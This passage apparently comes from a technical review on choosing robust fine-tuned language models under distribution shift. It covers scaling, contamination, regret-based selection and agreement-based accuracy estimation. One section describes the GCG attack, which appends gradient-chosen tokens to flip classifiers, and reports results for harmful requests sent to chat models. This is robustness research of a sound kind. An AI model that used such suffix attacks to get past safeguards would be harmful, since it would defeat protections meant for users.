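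The advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning shrinks with more training examples and disappears by about 1,000 examples for NLI and about 130 for sentiment. Most buyers with a labelled dataset have more examples than that. Prompting BERT with no training examples did not improve robustness further, since its scores lay on or below the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning.

The pretraining comparison used RoBERTa models trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. It comes closest to isolating how the amount of pretraining data affects the tasks a buyer cares about, though even the largest corpus is small by later standards.

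Results again differ between test sets in ways the averages don't show. After training on SST-2, larger BERT models do no better on IMDb even though their SST-2 scores rise, so their effective robustness falls. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since SST-2 has single sentences, IMdb has whole paragraphs, and larger models are no better at generalizing from one to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a small gain on IMDb for the same pairing, but it was smaller than the gain on SST. In question answering, more pretraining text makes no clear difference on average but helps on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

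This unevenness matters more for rankings than the averages do. Size helps on most sentiment tests but not on SST-2 to IMDb, so a small model can overtake a larger one when the only change is from sentences to paragraphs.

### Attacks aimed at each model

A fixed adversarial test set favours models that differ from the one attacked to create it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided this bias in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by attacking each classifier separately. They fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia and the newer Qwen2.5, on 20,000 examples per task. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models they used range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

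Their main attack, called GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's own gradients to find ten that change the answer. The researchers count how many correctly classified examples it flips. This converts to a score that a buyer can rank:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Larger Pythia models resist the attack much better on IMDb film reviews. The attack nearly always succeeds against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one, which therefore keeps an accuracy of about 76% or more. On spam detection, however, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters makes Pythia easier to fool, and size doesn't help when the task is picking the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models are also more robust on IMDb and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

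Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this, since the smallest Pythia model scores at least 98% on unaltered spam and the largest at least 99%. But, as in GLUE-X, each task had its own fine-tuning runs, so the results compare only the pretrained models that the runs started from. The attack suffixes also look nothing like the typos or polite insults that a forum filter would have to handle.

When Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, resistance improved with every increase in model size. They think this is because these versions had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each adversarial example. The effect of size therefore depends on how a model was trained, and a trend in plain fine-tuned classifiers may not hold for models with safety training, or vice versa.

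*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) suggests the same for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, when 10% of the training data contains a misleading pattern, the models rank from largest to smallest after preference training with DPO (42.4% for 70B, 40.4% for 8B and 37.4% for 3B). When 90% of the data contains the pattern, the order stays the same with DPO but reverses with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (31.4% for 70B, 33.4% for 8B and 33.8% for 3B). The gaps in the reversed ranking are small enough to be chance. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the bigger model is more robust once the training method changes.

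### Do OOD tests agree more for larger models?

The eight-model NLI comparison in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* speaks to this most directly. For OPT, the average partial correlation between OOD tests stayed near zero at every size. The averages for OLMo2, over the 21 pairs of tests and with the study's flexible curve, are less flat:

| OLMo2 size | Tuned on MNLI | Tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
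| 7B | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 13B | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 32B | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The values in the MNLI column rise with model size, but those in the SNLI column don't follow that order. Neither column is strong evidence about the effect of size, because there were only three runs per model and the 13B model barely learned the task.

Each of these figures also comes from checkpoints of a single model, so they don't show whether two tests would agree more on how to rank 32B models than 7B models. Testing this directly would require many models of each size, and most families have only one at each size.

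### Why size and text are hard to separate

Almost everything differs between model families. Qwen2.5 was trained with newer methods than Pythia and on about 60 times as much text. Howe and colleagues found smaller differences between model sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. They suspect that Qwen2.5's huge corpus, much of it written by larger models, is part of the reason, but outsiders can't test this because its developers haven't released the corpus.

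Statistics can't fully repair this. If size and amount of text (both as logarithms) correlate at ρ across a pool, a regression that tries to separate them estimates each effect with a variance

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as large as it would be if they were unrelated. At ρ = 0.9 that is 5.3 times, so a buyer would need over five times as many models for the same precision. The four BERT and RoBERTa models avoid the problem because they form a grid, with two sizes at each of two corpora. But in that grid the corpus and the training recipe still change together.

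Even comparing models from one family trained on one corpus doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model and over 21,000 for the 14-million-parameter one. A difference between these two models could come from size or from how thoroughly each learned its text. Training the larger model on more text would even out the ratio, but then the amount of text would vary with size again.

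Recent studies have begun to vary pretraining data while holding model size fixed. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the general corpus the same but gives only some models the data for a later training stage during pretraining. It does this mainly at 135 million parameters and repeats it at 1 billion. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) changes only the first half of pretraining, at 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Models that begin on a different distribution end up predicting English text worse at all three sizes, even though all models spend the second half on the same English text.

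So the order of a model's training data can matter as well as the amount. But the first study uses "robustness" to mean keeping a learned skill through further fine-tuning, and the second measures how well a model predicts text. Neither study ranks fine-tuned models on several out-of-distribution tests.

A clean experiment would cross model size with pretraining corpus. Three sizes, three corpora and three pretraining seeds would give 27 models. All of them should have the same architecture, tokeniser, pretraining recipe, fine-tuning examples and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The corpora should differ only in amount or only in variety, and none should contain the test sets. If they differ in amount, the researchers also have to decide whether to make extra passes over a small corpus to match the total training of a large one. They should report that choice, because repetition may have its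 own effects.

Such a grid would measure all three effects. Raw scores would show whether size or pretraining text raises OOD accuracy, and residuals would show whether either adds effective robustness. Tau between OOD tests, computed separately among the nine models of each size, would show whether rankings converge as models grow. These tau values would still be noisy, because tau between unrelated rankings of nine models has a standard deviation of 0.27. More models could be trained at small sizes. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining a 135-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or several hours on one modern accelerator.

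### Test examples in the pretraining data

Larger corpora also bring a greater risk of contamination. Suppose a model would score a on a test it had never seen, but its pretraining data contained a share m of the test's examples, and it gets a share r of those right. Its score rises by

m × (r − a)

If a fifth of a test's examples leaked into the pretraining data and the model remembers every answer, it gains 10 points on a test where it would otherwise have scored 50, but only 2 where it would have scored 90. Contamination therefore raises scores most on hard OOD sets and least on an ID test that the model nearly masters anyway, which looks just like effective robustness.

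Test examples in a pretraining corpus can make rankings look either less or more consistent across tests. If one model's corpus included PAWS but not ANLI, that model would rise on PAWS alone, and the two tests would appear to give conflicting evidence about robustness. If the corpus included both, the evidence would appear consistent. When a group of newer models does well on several public tests, part of that agreement could come from test examples in the web pages their developers collected.

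Release dates can sometimes rule out leaked answers. T5's pretraining text comes from an April 2019 web crawl, before ANLI or AdversarialQA were published, so leaked answers probably don't explain T5-3B's gains on those datasets. Yuan and colleagues argue that, for large language models, only text released after pretraining ended is certain to be new. Many popular OOD sets date from 2018 to 2022, so a model pretrained since then may have seen them.

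*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses two indirect checks for whether the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM models had trained on the test data. Min-K%++ looks at the tokens in a text that the model finds least predictable, because even those tend to be fairly predictable in text the model has trained on. The other check, from *Time Travel in LLMs*, gives a model the start of a test example and tests whether it can reproduce the rest. Both were inconclusive in most cases.

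The paper doesn't explain why, but NLI examples are poorly suited to either method. They are short, so there is little text to distinguish a memorised example from an easy one. Many of their sentences also come from public sources such as Wikipedia, so a model may have been trained on a sentence without having seen the pair or its label. In HANS, the templates also produce near-copies, so an unseen sentence can closely resemble one the model has seen.

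Searching the corpus directly would give better evidence. OLMo2's training data are open, but the researchers found them harder to search than expected, because most search tools need an enormous index. They point out that the models can't have memorised the tests outright, or their scores would be nearly perfect, but partial contamination is still possible. By the formula above, a model that remembered the answers to 30% of the examples in a balanced two-label test and guessed the rest would score 65%.

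A corpus can still contain a benchmark's training examples after its test examples are removed. FLAN, the collection of rewritten tasks in OLMo2's late training material, originally drew on the training portions of ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, among many others. Training on PAWS pairs makes the PAWS test less unfamiliar to a model, even though it doesn't reveal the test answers. Nobody has measured how much of OLMo2's lead on these tests comes from such training or from the direct contamination.

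A new test set made by the original procedure can show whether a model memorised test examples or only practised on the matching training data. Miller and colleagues built one for SQuAD from questions on new Wikipedia articles, and most models scored about as well as before. If one model's score drops much further than the others' on the new set, that model had probably memorised some of the old one. A model that had only practised on the matching training data would keep its lead on both sets. To measure the true size of that lead, a researcher would have to pretrain the model again without that data.

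## Choosing a model when the coming shift is uncertain

A team has to pick one model even when tests rank the candidates differently. The evidence supports first dropping the candidates that are clearly weak on familiar text, then scoring the rest on different kinds of unfamiliar text, checking which gaps exceed the noise between runs, and finally applying a rule for choosing. The team should settle on the rule before it sees the scores, because with several models and tests, some rule will often favour the model it already liked.

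### The first cut

ID accuracy is the easiest evidence to get, and a very low ID score usually means that a model hasn't learned the task. The best support for relying on it comes from Miller and colleagues, who found that image models with higher ID accuracy tended to be more accurate under shift, although the link was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images.

Even so, the cut should be loose. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image models that discarded every version without a top ID score, because this excluded any model that gave up some ID accuracy for robustness. They also prove that this trade-off can arise even in a simple linear model. Noisy labels are another reason for caution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively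 correlated.

Of the eight NLI models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, only SmolLM 3B, OLMo2 32B and OPT 30B ever rank first on an OOD set. A cutoff of 2 points below the best ID score would keep all three after SNLI tuning. After MNLI tuning, it would leave SmolLM as the only candidate, because OPT 30B scores 4.7 points lower on MNLI and OLMo2 32B scores 6.3 points lower. A 10-point cutoff keeps all three in both cases and still removes OLMo2 13B, which barely learned the task. Keeping a few extra candidates costs little, since labelling is usually the expensive part and the same labelled set can be used to test every model.

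### Different tests and real gaps

The remaining candidates need tests that differ in kind: at least one new source of text, one set on which a known shortcut fails, and one that changes the wording. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD benchmarks leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. A third test of that sort would mostly repeat the first two. (Each set also needs the usual checks for mismatched labels, scores near chance and candidates related to the model that annotators tried to fool.)

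Next, the team has to find out which gaps are real. If two models have standard deviations s_A and s_B over n fine-tuning runs each, the standard error of the gap between their means is

√((s_A² + s_B²) / n)

After SNLI tuning, SmolLM leads OLMo2 32B on PAWS by 6.7 points. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that lead is 0.7, so the lead is reliable. On ANLI, OLMo2 32B leads by 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the two models are effectively tied. With only three runs per model, a gap should be nearly three standard errors wide before it is strong evidence of a difference. SmolLM's 4.5-point lead over OPT 30B on MNLI, with a standard error of 2.7, is too small to meet that threshold.

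### What a wrong choice costs

Regret is the number of points a buyer loses by having picked one model when another would have done better on the text that arrives:

regret(m, j) = best score of any candidate on test j − score of model m on test j

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* doesn't calculate regret, but the figures below follow from its SNLI-tuned means, and readers can check them against the earlier score table. The mean covers all seven OOD sets when the choice is based on ID results, and the other six when it is based on one OOD set.

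| Chosen by | Model | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | OPT 30B | 13.1 | 26.6 (PAWS) |
| ANLI or WNLI | OLMo2 32B | 5.7 | 16.1 (SciTail) |
| MNLI, RTE, HANS or PAWS | SmolLM 3B | 3.8 | 14.2 (SciTail) |
| SNLI (ID) | OLMo2 32B | 4.9 | 16.1 (SciTail) |

Choosing a model by its SciTail results would have been slightly worse than choosing at random, which has a mean regret of 12.2 on the same six sets. Choosing by ID results does surprisingly well, given how poorly ID rankings predict PAWS rankings on this task.

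Most of SmolLM's regret comes from SciTail. Without its neutral examples, SciTail may only measure how often a model answers "Yes". If so, someone choosing a model could reasonably ignore it, and the mean regret of choosing by PAWS would fall from 3.8 to 1.7.

These figures are slightly too high, because the best of eight noisy scores is partly luck. They also depend on the tuning data. After MNLI tuning, choosing by SciTail again leads to OPT 30B, with a mean regret of 10.8, and choosing by RTE now does too. Choosing by PAWS again leads to SmolLM, but the mean regret is now 6.8.

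### Why rank correlation can mislead

For the SNLI-tuned models, Kendall's tau between MNLI and PAWS is only 0.14, yet choosing by MNLI loses no points on PAWS because SmolLM ranks first on both. Tau between WNLI and PAWS is 0.71, but choosing by WNLI loses 6.7 points on PAWS. Tau gives every pair of models the same weight, including pairs that no one choosing a model would consider, and ignores the size of the gaps. Regret measures only how far the chosen model scores below the best one.

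Even when two tests rank models almost identically, the top model on the first can score well below the best model on the second. Suppose the tests rank ten models in the same order except that the top two swap places. Only one of the 45 pairs changes order, so Kendall's tau is 0.96. But if those two models are 12 points apart on the second test, the model chosen from the first test scores 12 points below the best one.

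A low tau, especially among closely matched models, is therefore a reason to look at the top models' scores before deciding whether to reject a test.

### Average, worst case or weights

The model with the highest average score also has the lowest mean regret over all the sets, because every candidate's regret on a set is measured from the same best score. An average is steadier than any single test, and it makes sense to use one if each kind of text is about equally likely to turn up. Over the seven OOD sets, SmolLM averages 71.9, OLMo2 32B 70.2 and OPT 30B 63.9. The 1.7-point gap between the first two isn't decisive, since its standard error is about 0.9 even if noise is independent across the sets. But SmolLM has about a tenth as many parameters as OLMo2 32B, which would be reason enough for many buyers to choose it.

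An average also depends on how many sets of each kind the team collected. Four of these seven (HANS, ANLI, WNLI and PAWS) tend to rank models alike, and together they count for more than the other three. On those three, OPT 30B has the highest average, at 77.8 against 75.7 for SmolLM. Averaging within each group first, and then across the two groups, gives the groups equal weight. SmolLM still has the highest average this way, at 72.3 against 70.4 for OLMo2 32B.

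A single test set can hide opposite trends. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched an OOD set for a large subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They chose the subset using one group of models and checked it on others, so the result can't come from a quirk of the first group. In Civil Comments, they found such a subset of 25,000 comments, about half of the 52,823 in the OOD data. In their experiments, random subsets kept the usual positive trend, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

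Label counts could explain some of it, as they might for AdvCivil. Salaudeen and colleagues checked a chest X-ray subset and found almost the same label shares as in the full set. The same check is worth making on comments. Finding these subsets took hundreds of trained models, but the researchers have released their subsets. A buyer can also always report scores by label and by group.

A worst-case rule suits uses in which one bad failure outweighs many small gains, such as a filter that must not miss threats. The buyer can choose either the model with the highest minimum score or the one with the smallest maximum regret. A test that is too hard for every candidate can decide the choice by minimum score. Regret avoids this problem by measuring how far each model falls below the best available one on the same test. After SNLI tuning, SmolLM wins under both versions.

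After MNLI tuning, however, minimising the largest regret selects OPT 30B. Its largest regret is 20.1, against 21.0 for OLMo2 32B and 22.1 for SmolLM, but its mean regret is 9.3, while theirs are below 6. The choice depends on a couple of points on SciTail, where the spread between OLMo2 32B's runs is 9.5. A worst-case rule ignores most of the data, so it needs large test sets and more runs than an average does.

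Small groups make this worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected image models by their average accuracy over groups of validation examples. The validation scores overestimated the final test scores throughout, and on one dataset the selected model was not the best available. According to the study, a long search can turn up a model that gets a group of two examples right by luck. If each guess has an even chance of being right, a quarter of candidates would get both right, and among 20 candidates at least one almost certainly would.

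Weighting the tests is the best option for a buyer who knows roughly what text is coming. The buyer weights each test by the expected share of similar text and picks the model with the highest weighted average. Among the SNLI-tuned models, OPT 30B beats SmolLM only if text like SciTail makes up more than about 45% of the total, assuming the rest is spread evenly over the other six kinds. To choose between these two, the buyer only needs to know whether the share of SciTail-like text will be above or below that level.

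Observed features of the text don't capture everything about a shift. A forum owner can count short posts and gaming terms but may have no measure of sarcasm. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that established adjustments correct only for the observable part of a shift. Their method computes bounds on worst-case performance from an assumed strength for the unobserved part. The user still has to choose that strength, but can vary it to see how strong the unobserved part would have to be to change the decision.

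If a buyer knows little about future text, a reasonable default is to rule out any model that scores below a set minimum where errors would do serious harm, then compare the remaining models by their average scores across kinds of shift.

### When the new text has no labels

Often a team has plenty of text from the new setting but no labels for it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a way to estimate accuracy from how often models give the same answer. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* extended it to fine-tuned language models. It relies on two lines having the same slope a and intercept b:

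Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

The first line has a point for each model, and the second has a point for each pair of models. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and, like the logit, stretches the scale near 100%. Accuracy needs labels, but agreement only needs two sets of answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune at least three models on the same labelled ID data, and measure their ID accuracy.
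2. Measure how often each pair agrees on ID text and on the unlabelled new text.
3. Fit a line to the agreement figures, and continue only if it fits closely. The study used an R² above 0.95 as its threshold.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the fitted line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy should score about 79.5% on the new text, and one with 85% should score about 73.5%.

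This version, called ALine-S, can't help a buyer choose between models because, if a is positive, its estimates always rank them in the same order as their ID scores. It can show whether the whole pool is good enough for the new text. A second version, ALine-D, combines the agreement figures of all the pairs to solve for each model's accuracy, so its ranking can differ from the ID ranking. But if most candidates share a shortcut, they agree with each other where the shortcut fails. A model that gets those examples right disagrees with most of the others, so ALine-D is likely to underestimate its accuracy.

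The models must also make sufficiently different mistakes. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model changes each copy only a little, so they tend to make the same errors on unfamiliar text. They then agree too often, and the method overestimates accuracy. The study tested three ways to vary the copies: starting the new output layer (the "head") from different random values, shuffling the order of the training data, and giving each copy a different 10% of the data. These are ALine-D's average errors, as a percentage of the true score, for fully fine-tuned copies of one model.

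| Source of variety | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subsets | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random heads probably work best because each copy starts out using the same pretrained features differently, but the researchers offer no theory for this. However, when they froze GPT2-Medium and trained only the head on MNLI, data subsets gave a slightly smaller error on SNLI than random heads did, 5.3% against 5.9%. For models that write out their answers and have no separate head, all three sources gave similar lines, but the errors on Amazon passages were still 12% to 16%.

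Mixing pretrained models also adds variety, and the resulting set is closer to a real shortlist. The errors were smaller when the set included GPT, OPT and Llama models and used random heads.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Best confidence-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to new Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD to New York Times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| SQuAD to Reddit | 3.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
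| SQuAD to Amazon | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| MNLI to its "mismatched" part | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last column gives accuracy estimates based on the models' own confidence (for question answering, these estimate exact match instead of F1). Agreement does clearly better on Reddit and Amazon, where scores drop most. On new Wikipedia articles, it does worse than the best confidence-based method. The shift there is tiny, so assuming no drop might have worked even better.

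Both NLI shifts in the table are mild. The study didn't test the method on HANS or PAWS, where a buyer most needs help. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matches accuracy almost perfectly when no misleading cue is present, but this may not hold for tests designed around such cues. The method is also unreliable for checkpoints that weren't fine-tuned on the task. For OLMo 7B checkpoints answering SQuAD and Reddit questions zero-shot, the agreement line had an R² of only 0.89.

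A poor fit is still useful because the team learns from it not to rely on ID accuracy and to label some of the new text. In the study's image experiments, relying on ID accuracy despite a poor fit led to errors as high as 74%.

Other label-free methods rank domains for a given classifier, which can help decide where to spend a labelling budget but doesn't compare candidate models. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) train or prompt a second model to predict a classifier's errors, then rank domains by the classifier's estimated accuracy. For offensive tweets from 15 cities, the best predictor's ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. For 15 categories of Amazon reviews, the highest average was 0.39, and the predictor that did best on tweets averaged −0.02. Accuracy varied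 less between the review categories, so small errors in the estimates could change the order.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) describes a method that runs each generated answer through a second model and measures how unlikely the words are under that model, or how uncertain its predictions are. This can flag suspect answers after deployment, including some that the first model generated with high confidence.

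### What to publish with the choice

Someone judging the choice later needs enough detail to redo it under different assumptions. A useful write-up includes:

- every candidate the team tried, including those it dropped, with the ID cutoff, the fine-tuning data and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- how people or programs made each test set, its size and label shares, the score from always giving the most common label, and any candidate related to a model used in building it
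- each model's score on each set for every run, with results by label and by important groups
- the selection rule and weights, when the team fixed them, and which model would have won under the other rules
- the chosen model's regret on each set, and its score on fresh examples that played no part in the selection
- for estimates without labels, the number of models, the source of variety and the R² of the agreement line
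- what the team knows about test examples in the pretraining data, including inconclusive checks
- the kinds of text it expects but did not test

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* is a good example of several of these. It prints means and spreads for every OOD set, and states that it covers only NLI and that its contamination checks were mostly inconclusive. Publishing each model's answer to every test example would also let another buyer apply different weights, split the results into other groups and recalculate the regrets without running any of the models.
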